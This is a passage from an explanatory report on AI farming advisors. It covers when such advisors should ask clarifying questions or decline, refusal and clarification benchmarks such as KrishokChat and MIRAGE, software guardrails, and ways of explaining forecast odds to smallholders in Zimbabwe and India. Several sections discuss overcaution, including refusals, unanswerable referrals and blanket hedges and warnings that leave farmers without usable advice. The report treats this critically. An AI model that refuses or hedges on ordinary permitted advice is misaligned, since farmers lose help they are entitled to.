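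Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, built a system that makes this calculation before every question. The model lists what the user might mean and how likely each possibility is, then thinks up several questions and the likely replies to each. For every question, software works out

value of asking = expected result after the reply − best expected result now − cost of asking.

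The system asks the question with the highest value, then repeats the calculation, and acts once no question has a value above zero.

They compared this with asking questions until the model's confidence passed a fixed threshold. One test mixed a game of guessing an animal, worth one point, with diagnosing a disease from a patient's messages, worth ten. With 0.01 points deducted per question, their system scored 14.14 and the best fixed threshold scored 11.49. A fixed threshold requires the same confidence for both tasks, although a mistake about the disease matters ten times as much, and the stakes of farming questions vary at least that much.

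The method's weakness is that the model supplies the probabilities. If it wrongly gives a 99% probability that the farmer means potatoes, the estimated value of asking will be low. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) uses a similar method with the same weakness, since one model simulates the user, proposes the possible meanings and writes the answers.

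Researchers disagree about what the model should do when it knows the answer to only one version of the question. One set of instructions in *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) has the model answer without asking if it can't reliably give a different answer for any other reading. That makes sense for trivia, where a misunderstanding does little harm. It would be a bad rule for the farmer whose crop has yellow spots, because it's useful for the advisor to learn that the crop isn't potatoes, even if it then has nothing to recommend.

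### Which fact should it ask for first?

KrishokChat, the Bengali test described earlier, includes about 17,000 questions in which the farmer has left out something the advisor needs. To write these, Reza and colleagues started from full descriptions of a problem and removed one to three of six facts. They ranked the six facts by how well each separates one diagnosis from another.

| Fact | What it tells the advisor | Score |
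|---|---|---|
| Crop | Which plant is affected | 0.91 |
| Symptom | What the farmer can see | 0.84 |
| Onset | Whether it appeared suddenly, gradually or with the season | 0.62 |
| Severity | Whether it affects a patch or the whole field | 0.45 |
| Growth stage | Whether the plants are seedlings, flowering or mature | 0.38 |
| Chemical history | What the farmer has already applied | 0.31 |

The advisor should ask for the highest-ranked missing fact. For example, if a farmer writes that the leaves are turning yellow, the advisor should ask what the crop is.

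The exact scores are doubtful because Reza and colleagues define them as the variance of a probability, which cannot exceed 0.25, yet all six are higher. They must have been rescaled or calculated in some other way. Still, it makes sense to put the crop first, since the same yellow spots can mean different diseases on different plants, and a spray that is safe for one crop can kill another.

The order is less convincing further down, because it reflects only what helps with a diagnosis. Knowing what the farmer has already sprayed does little to identify the disease, so that question comes last. But if she sprayed the same product three days ago, a second dose could burn the crop or leave too much residue on the food. An advisor that is about to recommend a chemical should probably ask about earlier spraying before it asks how suddenly the spots appeared. The list also suits diseases better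 than other topics. To recommend a planting date, the advisor needs to know where the farm is, and to recommend fertiliser, it needs to know about the soil.

### How often do models ask or decline when they should?

KrishokChat also has about 3,200 requests that an advisor should turn down, in 12 categories. In five of them the farmer has left out something important:

- a request for a chemical when nobody has confirmed the pest or disease
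- a request for a treatment when the pest is unknown
- a request for a treatment that doesn't name the crop
- a request for a dose without details of how the farmer will use it
- a request for a diagnosis based on one vague symptom

Four more exclude the subjects of animal health, human health, loans and subsidies, and law. The last three cover requests to guarantee a yield or a cure, insults about a dialect, and requests to hide a risk or falsify records.

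Reza and colleagues tested six models on 51 requests to decline and 272 that called for a question.

| Model | Declined when it should | Asked when it should | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 37% | 21% | 24% |
| Gemini 2.5 FL | 18% | 20% | 20% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 29% | 17% | 19% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 35% | 1% | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12% | 1% | 3% |
| KrishokChat-4B | 2% | 0% | 0.3% |

The best model met the test's criteria in only 24% of cases. KrishokChat-4B, the team's own model, did so in one of 323 cases. The team suspects that it learned to always answer because its further training used only examples that contain an answer. That is plausible, but they didn't test the model before this training, so they can't say how much of the problem was already there.

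The test's model responses are also open to question, because they come from fixed templates that the researchers wrote. When a farmer wants a pesticide for an unidentified pest on rice, the model response is that someone must identify the pest first and that the farmer should take a photo or description to the nearest extension officer. An advisor that can recognise pests might do better to ask the farmer for the photo. The test is also inconsistent about treatment requests that don't name the crop, because the advisor is supposed to decline them in one part and ask for the crop in the other.

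Other categories depend on what a service is for. KrishokChat has the advisor decline questions about subsidies, but India's Kisan e-Mitra exists to answer questions about a government payment. So the low scores don't mean that the models gave dangerous advice in three quarters of cases. But strict templates are unlikely to explain why Qwen and Llama each asked the expected question only three times in 272 attempts.

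A test based on real conversations also found that models have trouble deciding when to ask a question. *MIRAGE* (Dongre, Gui and colleagues, 2025) used 6,306 conversations from Ask Extension, an American service where experts answer questions online, mostly from gardeners and small growers. At a given point in a conversation, the model had to decide whether to respond or ask for more information, and its choice was compared with the expert's. GPT-4o agreed with the expert 63% of the time, or 65.5% when told to reason step by step. Without step-by-step reasoning, three of the six models agreed with the expert less than half the time.

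A simple statistical program trained on such conversations was right about 70% of the time, and 89% of the time when the researchers also gave it a list of the known and missing facts. The hard part is therefore noticing which missing fact matters. Newer models may be better at this, and an American gardener's question may differ from a smallholder's. Even so, an expert's real choices are a fairer standard than a template.

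### Taking the decision away from the model

If a model doesn't reliably ask for missing details, ordinary software can do it. KrishokTech checks each request before it reaches the language model. Reza and colleagues tested it on 200 treatment questions from farmers, 30 of which didn't name a crop. The software stopped all 30 to ask for the crop and let the other 170 through.

The system also applies thresholds to photos. If the photo classifier's confidence in its first choice of crop is at least 90%, and at least 20 points higher than in its second, the system accepts the first choice. If confidence in the first choice is at least 40% but doesn't meet both conditions, the farmer picks between the top two. Below 40%, the system asks for another photo. The team hasn't shown that these percentages are reliable for crops the classifier wasn't trained to recognize.

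For some requests, the system declines and gives the farmer a phone number. It gives the government's farm helpline to anyone who asks how to use paraquat, a very poisonous weedkiller, and the emergency number in response to messages about poisoning or self-harm. A version of these rules with only formal Bengali and English terms caught one of 85 risky requests written in informal or phonetic spellings. Once the software could convert those spellings, it caught all 85 and let through all 15 harmless questions. The team wrote the risky requests themselves, so real farmers will probably use spellings it misses.

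Instructions to the model and rules in software work best together. Without instructions to be careful, the team's small model complied with 147 of 280 unsafe requests. With them, it complied with 30, and the software would have blocked 17 of those, leaving 13. Software rules can block only the kinds of requests their writers anticipated. Nobody has tested whether farmers do better with this system than without it.

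### Is a missing dose worse than a wrong one?

Declining too often also does harm, and developers disagree about whether to risk errors or omissions. Singh and colleagues at Digital Green would rather include something slightly imprecise than leave out a dose or a safety precaution. The KrishokChat team thinks wrong doses are more likely than omissions to cause harm in the field, but neither group measured such harm.

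The answer-or-decline rule helps here if we apply it to each statement separately. Digital Green is clearly right about precautions. If unnecessary gloves cost $2 and necessary ones prevent a $50 medical bill, the advisor should mention gloves whenever there is more than a 4% chance that they are needed.

Whether the advisor should give a dose depends on how wrong the dose might be and what the farmer would do without it. A urea rate that is 10% too high wastes a little money. Ten times too much insecticide can ruin the crop, so it would be misleading to call that dose "imprecise". If the farmer would otherwise read the correct dose on the label, leaving it out does almost no harm and the confidence threshold for answering stays near 91%. If she would guess, and lose $300 on average by guessing, the threshold is only 23%. Farmers who buy a little pesticide from an opened container, with no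 label to read, may well have to guess.

In Digital Green's results, further training gave GPT-4o Mini's answers, on average, just over two more statements that matched the expert's and nearly three more that didn't. By this rough measure, the training improves the advice if a matching statement helps at least 1.2 times as much as an unmatched one hurts. That is probably true of most farming advice, but not of pesticide doses.

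The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Singh and colleagues also say that a responsible service should flag uncertain answers so that an expert can take over, and add safety warnings to advice on pesticides and diseases. Li and colleagues want high-risk questions to go to local experts when the evidence is insufficient, but their proposed rules, which nobody has tested, mostly let the advisor give part of an answer instead of refusing.

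| Subject | What the advisor should do | What it should not do |
|---|---|---|
| Pesticides | Cite the label or official guidance and remind the farmer of local rules | Recommend doses the label doesn't allow, or unclear mixtures |
| Plant disease | Give possible causes, ways to check and advice to confirm locally | Give a definite diagnosis from text alone |
| Fertiliser and investment | Mention soil tests, crop stage and local conditions | Promise a fixed yield or profit |
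| Government schemes | Explain the policy, its timing and who runs it | Decide whether the farmer is eligible |
| Food safety | Answer cautiously and suggest contacting a regulator or professional | Help anyone evade the rules |

The pesticide rule would have ruled out the four-chemical mixture that killed the sesame in Chuzhou. But such rules require people to answer the referred questions. If FarmerChat had referred one in ten of its eight million answers, agronomists and extension officers, who are already too few, would have received 800,000 extra questions. A referral that nobody answers helps the farmer no more than a refusal, so a service should save referrals for questions where a mistake would be serious and the farmer can reach someone.

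### Answering only the safe part

An advisor that isn't sure enough to recommend a spray can often still give useful advice by splitting it into parts and checking each part against its own threshold. For the potato farmer, the parts might look like this, again with invented figures.

| Advice | Gain if right | Loss if wrong | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wear gloves when handling the spray | $50 | $2 | 4% |
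| Try the spray on one strip and wait | $35 | $10 | 22% |
| Pick off the worst leaves | $10 | $3 | 23% |
| Spray the whole field | $40 | $400 | 91% |

If the advisor is 80% sure of the spray, it can suggest spraying a strip, but not the whole field. A strip test would reveal quick damage like that in Chuzhou, but not whether the fungicide is wrong for the disease. Waiting can also be risky because late blight can destroy a potato field within a couple of weeks, so the first steps have to include a quick way to resolve the remaining uncertainty.

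KrishokTech gives this kind of partial answer. While it waits for the farmer to name her crop, it shows a card of non-chemical guidance and an option to contact the helpline.

People also seem to dislike partial answers less than refusals. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 480 people rated chatbot responses to requests that might or might not be harmful. Partial answers cut negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. But those answers were deliberately vague and didn't mention that anything was missing. That may be fine when someone asks for offensive jokes, but it would be dangerous for a farmer, who could mistake general remarks about fungicides for complete advice and spray.

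An advisor should therefore say what it is leaving out and why. Giving a reason also seems to make a refusal easier to accept. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), an experiment with about 600 people, participants felt less negative about refusals if their chatbot explained them. How often it refused made no clear difference overall, although people who strongly disliked uncertainty minded frequent refusals more. Neither experiment involved farmers with a crop at risk.

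Software can also create a partial answer by accident. When KrishokTech finds an unsupported dose, it deletes that sentence and sends the rest. In a test, it caught 114 of 118 wrong doses that the team had inserted and did not change any of the 38 correct answers. But the remaining text may still name the chemical, and a farmer who has already decided to spray could guess the dose. On the web version, she can open a panel that shows what the system removed, but a text message has no such panel and very little room. When the team simply cut 100 long answers down to 160 characters, only 23 still contained the dose, compared with 94 when they used a program written to keep the important details.

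## How should uncertainty be explained to a farmer?

An AI advisor that decides to answer still has to tell the farmer what could go wrong, and sound odds can do harm if the farmer misreads them. In 1997 forecasters in Zimbabwe gave the coming season a 50% chance of below-normal rain, 35% of near-normal rain and 15% of above-normal rain. Many farmers took this to mean that no rain would come, and they planted less. Rainfall turned out close to normal, which made the forecast look wrong even though it had given that outcome a 35% chance. Patt warns in *Evaluating the value of seasonal climate forecasts for subsistence farmers* that one apparent error like this can lower trust for years and make farmers unwilling to use forecasts at all.

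### Practising with odds in Zimbabwe

One explanation was that subsistence farmers can't work with probabilities. To test this, Patt and two colleagues asked nearly 100 farmers from seven communities to bet on a roulette wheel that was half red and half green. A winning bet on red paid two Zimbabwe dollars and a winning bet on green paid three, so green was always the better choice. In the first five rounds, almost every farmer placed some bets on red.

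In the second game, the team marked parts of the wheel "good rains" and "drought", and the farmers bet by planting maize or millet. Maize paid five dollars in good rains and nothing in a drought. Millet paid three dollars in good rains and two in a drought. If p is the chance of good rains, the average payoff is 5p for maize and 3p + 2(1 − p) for millet, so maize pays more on average only when p is above 50%. Over ten rounds the researchers changed the size of the two areas, and the farmers changed their bets in response.

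The group then played five more rounds of the first game. This time almost half put every bet on green, including close to 60% of the women and just over 30% of the men. More than half still made some poor bets, and the improvement may have come from playing more rounds of any game. Even so, the farmers could use odds once they had seen a few outcomes, and a radio forecast doesn't give them that experience.

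From 2000 to 2004, the team also explained real forecasts at yearly workshops in four farming communities, with about 50 farmers at each. The farmers began by comparing the previous season's forecast with the rain that fell, and described the local signs they used to predict the next season. The researchers then presented the odds for the coming season, answered questions and used local rainfall records to show what the odds meant in amounts of rain. Finally, extension officers discussed which seed to plant and when.

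*Effects of seasonal climate forecasts and participatory workshops among subsistence farmers* (Patt, Suarez and Gwata, 2005) tested whether this helped. It surveyed farmers after the 2003 and 2004 harvests, obtained usable data from 495 households, and compared each farmer's harvest with the same farmer's past harvests. Farmers who said the forecast had changed their decisions did 3.6% better than the others in the first year, a difference that could be chance, and 18.7% better in the second. Over both years the difference was 9.4%.

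The workshops made farmers much more likely to use the forecast. Most of those who attended changed a decision because of it, compared with about 10% of those who had heard it some other way. This comparison covers only two of the four communities, because those who attended in the other two were unusually good farmers.

These results are weaker evidence than a randomised trial would give. Farmers chose whether to attend and whether to use the forecast, and more capable farmers may be more likely to do both. Farmers also estimated their own harvests. The workshops both explained the odds and gave advice about seed, so the survey can't show which of the two mattered. Farmers said they trusted the forecast more after asking questions about it. An AI advisor can also answer questions, at any hour, but it can't bring 50 neighbours together to discuss the answers.

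Forecasts stayed hard to use when farmers couldn't ask questions about them. In *Accessing seasonal weather forecasts and drought prediction information for rural households*, Grey (2019) surveyed 217 households in another Zimbabwean district, where almost half got their seasonal forecast by radio. Some found the forecasts unreliable and hard to understand.

### A range of dates in Telangana

NBER's *Weather Forecasts and Farming Practices in India* describes a stricter test in Telangana, a southern Indian state where the average farm is one hectare. Fiona Burlig and four other economists randomly divided 250 villages into three groups. Households in 100 villages received a forecast of the monsoon about 40 days ahead, households in 50 received rainfall insurance, and households in the other 100 received neither. J-PAL, a research network that specialises in such trials, reports the results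 in *The Impact of Long-Range Weather Forecasts for Farmers’ in India*.

The message said the monsoon was "likely to start" between 11 and 19 June, a dry spell would probably follow until 29 June, and continuous rain would come after that. The researchers had first asked every farmer when they expected the rains. Some expected them up to four weeks earlier than others, so the same message was good news for some farmers and bad news for others.

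| | Expected the rains earlier than forecast | Expected them about when forecast | Expected them later than forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land planted | 22% less | No change | 21% more |
| Crops | 31% less likely to add a crop | No change | 36% more likely to grow a cash crop |
| Farm profit | $341 lower | No change | $493 higher |
| Running a business off the farm | 42% more | Not reported | 35% less |

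The changes in planting are clearer than the profit and business figures, which are uncertain partly because severe floods hit the area. Overall, farmers' expectations were 27% closer to the forecast than expectations in the comparison villages, and food consumption per person rose by 7%.

Telling all of these farmers to plant more, or to plant less, would have suited only some of them. Instead, they got information about the rain from the forecast, and each farmer combined it with their own plans. This is a good model for an AI advisor because it rarely knows a farmer's plans.

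The forecasting model produces a probability for each possible date, and the researchers simplified these into a range to make the forecast easy to understand, according to IPS News. The word "likely" didn't tell farmers how probable the range was. According to J-PAL, the method was right about 73% of the time when tested against the past 50 years, so it would have missed in roughly one year out of four. It was very accurate in the trial year, so the trial can't show what farmers lose when they trust a range and the rain arrives outside it. The trial also had no group that received a single date, so it shows that farmers can act on a range but not that a range works better than a single date.

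### Weekly odds for 38 million farmers

The next forecasts went to far more people. In 2024 a pilot sent 850,000 farmers in Telangana a nine-day range for the start of the monsoon, according to *Scaling farmers’ access to accurate, timely, and relevant weather forecasts* by Precision Development (PxD), a nonprofit that advises farmers by phone. In 2025 the Indian government texted weekly odds to about 38 million farmers in 13 states.

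The case for odds comes from Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026), in *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making*, who designed the forecasts. A forecaster doesn't know each farmer's savings, seed or other income, so no single instruction can suit everyone. Suppose, in an invented example, that planting at the first rain earns an extra $30 if the rain continues, but a dry spell would kill the seedlings. That would cost one farmer $100 and another, who has spare seed, $40. If the chance of a dry spell is 30%, the first farmer's average result from planting early is

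0.7 × $30 − 0.3 × $100 = −$9,

and the second farmer's is

0.7 × $30 − 0.3 × $40 = $9.

The first should wait and the second should plant. A message that says only "wait" or only "plant" is wrong for one of them.

Aitken and colleagues prove a general version of this. A farmer who hears the odds can always ignore the detail and do what she would have done after a simpler message, so the detail can't leave her worse off on average. The proof assumes the odds are calibrated and the farmer understands them. It also ignores the time and effort it takes to listen to the extra detail on a phone call.

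One of the AI weather models was overconfident, so the team combined two such models with 124 years of rainfall records to get calibrated odds. They also allowed for what farmers can see for themselves. In one area, the historical dates alone give a 9% chance that the rains will start in the week after 26 June, but the chance is 42% if they haven't started by 26 June. An advisor that quotes the 9% to a farmer whose field is still dry would be ignoring something she already knows.

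Even the word "monsoon" needed care, because farmers in focus groups generally didn't count rain in April or May as monsoon rain. The team therefore forecast only the start of lasting rain after the monsoon had reached Kerala, in the far south. In *India's AI monsoon predictions inspire investment*, the plant physiologist Arun Shanker says a false start to the rains can leave farmers with dead seedlings, the cost of sowing again and lost time in the season.

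The 2025 season was a good test of the forecasts because the monsoon reached the mainland eight days early, on 24 May, but stopped moving north on 29 May for more than two weeks. The forecasts predicted the pause, and they scored about 20% better than historical dates alone. Parasnath Tiwari, a farmer in Madhya Pradesh, told PxD (2025) that he had switched to more lucrative crops because the forecast convinced him that the season would be long enough. PxD had tested the wording with farmers in several rounds before the messages went out.

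The finding that 31% to 52% of farmers changed their plans is harder to interpret, because nobody asked similar farmers who had received no message, and many farmers adjust their plans every year. The finding comes from telephone surveys in the states of Madhya Pradesh and Bihar, according to Agritimes' *Government pilots AI-based local monsoon forecasting to aid Kharif sowing* (2026). PxD's *Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination to Farmers in India* describes a better comparison in the state of Odisha, where 57 randomly chosen blocks (subdivisions of a district) received both voice calls and texts and 61 received only texts. The researchers asked about 2,000 farmers whether they remembered, understood and used the forecasts. The registry lists the experiment as completed but gives no results.

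### What happened in 2026

On 11 May 2026 the India Meteorological Department launched its own AI forecasts of the monsoon's arrival (Mukherjee 2026, *IMD Launches AI Monsoon Forecast Model*). They cover 3,196 blocks, come out every Wednesday and give odds for up to four weeks ahead.

On 15 May the department forecast that the monsoon would reach Kerala by 26 May, five days early, according to Saha, Prasanna and Ravikanth (2026) in *When the rains miss ‘Ashar’*. Headlines gave a single date, but the forecast had a margin of error of four days. The monsoon arrived about five days after the end of that margin, according to a calculation in Deccan Chronicle's *Monsoon* (2026). Saha and colleagues describe how the delay and erratic June rain shortened the time that smallholders without irrigation had for sowing.

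A farmer in northern India shouldn't have planned around the date for Kerala even if it had been right, because Aitken and colleagues note that it has little correlation with the start of the rains in the rest of the country. When a farmer asks when the monsoon will come, an AI advisor should look up the odds for her own block, because a news search will probably turn up the Kerala date.

The department also gave a 60% chance of a season with deficient rain (Sangomla, 2026, *Monsoon 2026 has arrived, but India’s rain season begins under El Niño*). In 1997, many Zimbabwean farmers took a similar probability, 50%, to mean that drought was certain. Adding that four such seasons in ten would not be deficient might prevent the same mistake. By August the department's AI weather advisories had reached about 52.8 million farmers, according to IndiAgri.

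### Does hearing about risk put farmers off fertiliser?

An earlier trial in northern Nigeria suggests that farmers won't stop investing when they hear about possible losses, as a developer may worry they will. Oyinbo and colleagues (2022), in *Digital Extension, Price Risk, and Farm Performance*, gave maize growers fertiliser advice for their own plots and also told one group how much the return could vary. The advice alone improved how farmers applied fertiliser but didn't clearly increase how much they used. Farmers who also heard about varying returns invested somewhat more, and the difference lasted beyond the first year, though the effects were small.

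The trial that Chamberlin and colleagues registered in June 2026 tests the same idea with a chatbot. It divides 240 villages into four equal groups of 420 households each. Every household gets a recommended fertiliser package, rainfall forecasts and access to a chatbot in its own language on Telegram.

- The first group's chatbot gives single figures for the expected return.
- The second group's chatbot also explains how harvests and prices vary, with returns for different scenarios.
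- The third group uses the second chatbot and watches a short video about risk and how to ask about it.
- The fourth group uses the second chatbot and plays a game for real rewards, in which farmers choose how much fertiliser to buy, see how the season turns out and learn to ask the chatbot about their chances.

The game resembles the roulette wheel in Zimbabwe. The video takes about as long as the game and covers similar material, so comparing the last two groups should show whether farmers learn more from practice than from explanation. The trial has no results yet, and its findings will apply most directly to farmers with Android phones, who are probably not the poorest.

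Lower fertiliser spending in the risk groups wouldn't necessarily be a failure. Aitken and colleagues give an example of a farmer who earns 100 in a normal year and nothing in a drought, which comes one year in ten. Insurance would change these incomes to 81 and 16. Without a forecast, she doesn't buy it. With a forecast, she learns when the chance of drought has risen to 50%, which happens one year in five, and buys insurance in those years. Her average income falls from 90 to 89.7, but she is better off because she is less often left with nothing.

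One proposal is to count how many farmers change a decision, since this is easier to measure than profit and doesn't depend on one season's weather. But the count is useful only if farmers understood the message. In 1997, Zimbabwe's farmers changed their decisions and many were worse off. The Nigerian researchers are also measuring how well farmers understand risk, which will be needed to interpret the other results.

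### Percentages, counts, words, ranges and scenarios

None of these trials compared different ways of stating the same odds. The table shows five ways to state them, using the earlier fertiliser example, in which two years in ten are dry. The last two columns are partly based on judgement.

| Format | Example | Advantage | What can go wrong by phone or in translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage | "There is a 20% chance of a dry year" | Short and exact | Hard for people with little schooling, who may not know what it is 20% of |
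| Count | "Two years in ten are dry" | Small whole numbers are easy to say and remember | "Year" may mean a season to the farmer |
| Verbal phrase | "A dry year is possible" | Sounds natural in conversation | People hear different odds, and translation can change the strength |
| Range | "You could lose $50 or gain $90" | Includes the worst result | Doesn't tell the farmer how likely each end is |
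| Scenarios | "In a good year you gain $90, in a dry year you lose $50" | Ties each result to something she knows | Takes longest, so she may forget the first part |

Even people who see percentages every day can misread them. For *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, Gigerenzer and colleagues (2005) asked people in five cities what that forecast meant. New York was the only city where most people knew it meant rain on about three in ten days like that one. Others thought it would rain for 30% of the day or over 30% of the area. A farmer could make the same mistake about a 30% chance of a dry spell and conclude that 70% of her field would be fine.

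Using a count avoids this because the advisor has to say what is being counted, such as years. The advisor must still choose the right unit. Embu has two rainy seasons a year, so "two years in ten" and "two seasons in ten" mean different things to a bean farmer there. A farmer may also expect bad years to alternate with good ones, and so feel safe after a drought. The advisor can correct that by adding, "Last year's drought doesn't make this year safer."

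Verbal phrases are the least reliable way to explain uncertainty. The UN's climate panel uses "very likely" for a chance above 90%, but Budescu and colleagues found in 2009 that readers took it to mean a much lower chance. A translation program can weaken "likely" to "possibly", and software that shortens an answer for a text message can drop the word altogether, and the farmer can't notice either change. If the advisor calculates the odds as a number, it should keep the number through translation and choose the words afterwards.

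A date range like Telangana's works for farmers because they can compare it with their own plans. It also needs a phrase showing how often it fails, such as "in about one year out of four, the rain comes outside these dates". Money ranges need more care because "You could lose $50 or gain $90" sounds like an even bet, although the good year is more than twice as likely as the dry one.

Scenarios are the best format for advice that depends on the season, because the farmer will see which one happens. "If it hasn't rained by the 20th, plant the short-season beans instead" tells her what to do in either case. In a voice call, the advisor should give only two or three scenarios and put the dangerous one last, where she is most likely to remember it.

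A voice advisor, unlike a text message, can also check that the farmer understood. A third of the farmers who used the AIEP services found some information hard to understand. The advisor can ask, "In how many years out of ten would you lose money?" and explain again if she gets it wrong. This takes several more seconds, so it makes most sense before an expensive decision. For people who can't read, it may be the only check.

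### "I'm not sure" and the warning on every answer

An advisor may be unsure of its own answer as well as of what will happen. Kim and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, tested whether admitting this makes people more careful. About 400 people answered medical questions with help from a fictional AI search engine that was sometimes wrong. When its answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and answered more questions correctly, though they still followed some of its wrong answers. An impersonal phrase such as "it's not clear" had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance.

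The participants were not farmers, and they read the answers in English, but the result still shows that a few words expressing doubt can change how much people rely on an answer. Those words help only if they appear mainly on doubtful answers. If an advisor says "I'm not sure" as often about correct doses as about wrong ones, farmers will ignore good advice along with the bad.

The wording also has to fit the kind of uncertainty. If the advisor says "I'm not sure whether it will rain in May," the farmer may think a better advisor would know. "Nobody can know yet, but May is dry in three years out of ten" is more accurate, and it lets the farmer see that there is no point in waiting for a better answer. "I'm not sure" fits when someone could find the missing information, as in "I'm not sure this is blight, because I can't see the underside of the leaf." The farmer then also knows to check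 the underside of the leaf.

A warning on every answer doesn't help the farmer tell good answers from bad. Suppose 10 of every 100 answers are wrong. If all 100 carry the notice "AI can make mistakes", an answer with the notice still has a 10% chance of being wrong. Now suppose the advisor puts a warning on only 20 answers, including six of the ten wrong ones. An answer with the warning is then wrong 30% of the time (6 out of 20), and an answer without it is wrong 5% of the time (4 out of 80). The farmer can check the answers that carry a warning with a neighbour or an extension officer and act on the others.

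A general notice can still be useful once, to tell a new user that the advisor makes mistakes. It would be more useful if it gave the error rate for a topic, such as "about one in ten of my answers about pests is wrong", if the service has measured this. Repeating the notice takes time on every call and teaches people to ignore warnings. Wu, whose sesame died in Chuzhou, never noticed the warning in his chat.

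### The case for precise advice

Hedged advice can be useless. A farmer buying fertiliser has to choose a number of bags, and "apply fertiliser according to local conditions" doesn't tell her how many. Singh and colleagues list such generic advice among the main faults of ordinary models. They train theirs to give "precise values rather than hedged ranges", and they score answers higher for naming a crop, a time and a quantity.

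In a blind comparison, four agronomists preferred the further-trained model's answer for 203 of 308 questions (66%). They judged overall quality, including correctness and completeness, so the result doesn't show that they preferred those answers for their precision alone. It also doesn't show what farmers would prefer or do.

Training a model to give precise values risks teaching it to be precise about things nobody knows precisely. If a manual recommends planting between 10 and 30 June depending on the rain, "plant on 20 June" is more specific but worse advice. When two of Singh and colleagues' reviewers scored the same answers, they agreed more than 90% of the time on quantities such as doses, but less often on timing and on choices such as organic or chemical methods. The model was also weakest on harvest dates. A range only makes advice harder to follow when experts agree on a number,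 but it is useful when the right answer depends on the season or the farm, because a single number would hide the disagreement.

The reviewers' scoring allows for uncertainty. They count an answer as more specific if it includes quantities, a comparison or a trade-off, and when two methods are both sound, they mark both as valid. "Use 60 kg of urea, but only if the soil is moist" is therefore more specific than "use 60 kg of urea".

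An advisor can be precise about the action and still be honest about the uncertain result. "Buy one bag, and expect to lose money on it in two years out of ten" gives the farmer an amount to buy and the odds she needs to decide whether to buy it. If the planting date is uncertain, the advisor can give a clear rule instead, such as "Plant once the soil is wet to the depth of your hand." The farmer can check the soil herself, so the advice still works if the forecast is wrong.

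The Telangana trial supports this view. Its farmers received date ranges and acted on them, changing how much land they planted by about a fifth. But they had weeks to think, and researchers visited them at home. It is still unclear whether someone on a two-minute call can use a range as well.

Pesticide doses are an exception. A farmer can't measure out a dose from "between 0.5 and 5 ml per litre", and she shouldn't just pick the middle of the range. If the advisor isn't confident of the dose, it should leave the dose out, explain why and tell her where to find it.

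### One answer, written three ways

Suppose a farmer asks whether to buy fertiliser for her maize, using the same figures as before. The fertiliser costs $60, and it leaves her $90 better off in a good year, $20 better off in a middling year and $50 worse off in a dry one. The advisor could give a single figure:

> Yes. Buy $60 of fertiliser for this plot. You will earn $41 more than you spend.

It could hedge:

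> Fertiliser may raise your yield, but results vary with the rain, your soil and other factors. This answer could be wrong. Please check with an extension officer before you decide.

Or it could give her the odds and a choice:

> Fertiliser for this plot costs $60. Out of ten seasons, you can expect about five good ones that leave you $90 ahead and three middling ones that leave you $20 ahead. In the other two, the rain is poor and you lose $50. If losing $50 would leave your family short of food, I suggest buying half, which would cut your loss in a dry season to about $25. Has fertiliser worked on this plot before?

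The first answer is easy to act on, and it is good advice for a farmer with $1,000 in the bank. But it leaves out the $50 loss, which the family with $40 in savings can't afford.

The second answer is true, but the farmer probably knew all of it already. It leaves out the price, the size of the loss and how often it happens, and it refers her to an officer she may not be able to reach. The answer would be the same for any crop, which is a good sign that it is an empty hedge.

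The third answer lets both farmers choose well. The richer one can see that fertiliser pays in eight seasons out of ten and buy the full amount, while the poorer one can see the possible $50 loss and buy half. The advisor doesn't need to ask how much money they have, which many people wouldn't want to tell a chatbot. The last question deals with the other kind of uncertainty. If fertiliser has failed on this plot in a year of good rain, the soil may not respond to it, in which case the odds don't apply.

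Its weakness is length. It has about 70 words, which take around half a minute to say, compared with 16 words for the first. A farmer may not remember five sums of money after one hearing. But the advisor can mention risk without taking longer than the single-figure answer:

> Fertiliser usually pays, but in two years out of ten you would lose about $50.

That is 15 words, and it includes the fact that matters most to the poorer family. The advisor can give the full version if she asks. The main figures would also fit in a text message: "Fertiliser: $60. Of 10 seasons, 5 gain $90, 3 gain $20, 2 lose $50. Can't risk $50? Buy half." This is 93 characters in English, but a Hindi version would probably need two messages, because one text message holds only 70 characters in the Devanagari script.

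The third answer depends on accurate odds. An advisor can often estimate how many years are dry from local rainfall records, but its estimate of the money at stake depends on prices and on trials that may come from other soils. An advisor with no basis for a count shouldn't make one up, since "two years in ten" sounds as if somebody had counted. It can still describe the worst case: "If the rains fail, you could lose most of the $60. I don't know how often that happens where you live." A neighbour who has farmed there for 30 years may well know how often it happens.

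## When should the AI advisor defer to local knowledge?

Local knowledge is what farmers have learned about their area's soils, weather, crops and markets from their own experience and each other's, such as a neighbour's memory of 30 seasons. It often conflicts with official advice. A manual may recommend one crop per field where everyone grows three, or a planting date that the whole village ignores. How much weight an AI advisor should give the farmer's view depends on what the disagreement is about.

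### The case for trusting farmers

The geographer Paul Richards made the best-known case for local knowledge in *Indigenous Agricultural Revolution* (1985). After years of research in West Africa, he argued that scientists should look for changes smallholders are already making and build on them. In *Essai sur la contribution de Paul Richards a la comprehension de l'agriculture* (1988), Kalala sums up the implication for policy, which is that farming changes fastest when the state puts its resources behind changes small farmers already want.

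Richards also explained why a good farmer's field can look disorderly. The farmer sows, a dry spell kills some seedlings, she fills the gaps with another crop, and then she runs short of labour and leaves a corner unweeded. Flachs and Richards, in *Playing development roles* (2018), compare these adjustments to musical improvisation and say this raises doubts about field trials as a guide to what farmers should do. A photo of the field would show an AI advisor the results of the adjustments but not the reasons for them.

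Robert Chambers, in *Rural Development: Putting the Last First* (1983), criticized professionals for assuming that knowledge flows only from them to farmers. James Scott's *Seeing Like a State* (1998) gives an example of what they miss. An old man in a Malaysian village saw red ants ruining a mango tree. He laid palm fronds where black ants would lay eggs in them, waited until the eggs were about to hatch, and leaned the fronds against the tree. The black ants drove out the red ones. To do this, he had to know how both kinds of ant behave and how long the eggs take to hatch, which he had learned by watching.

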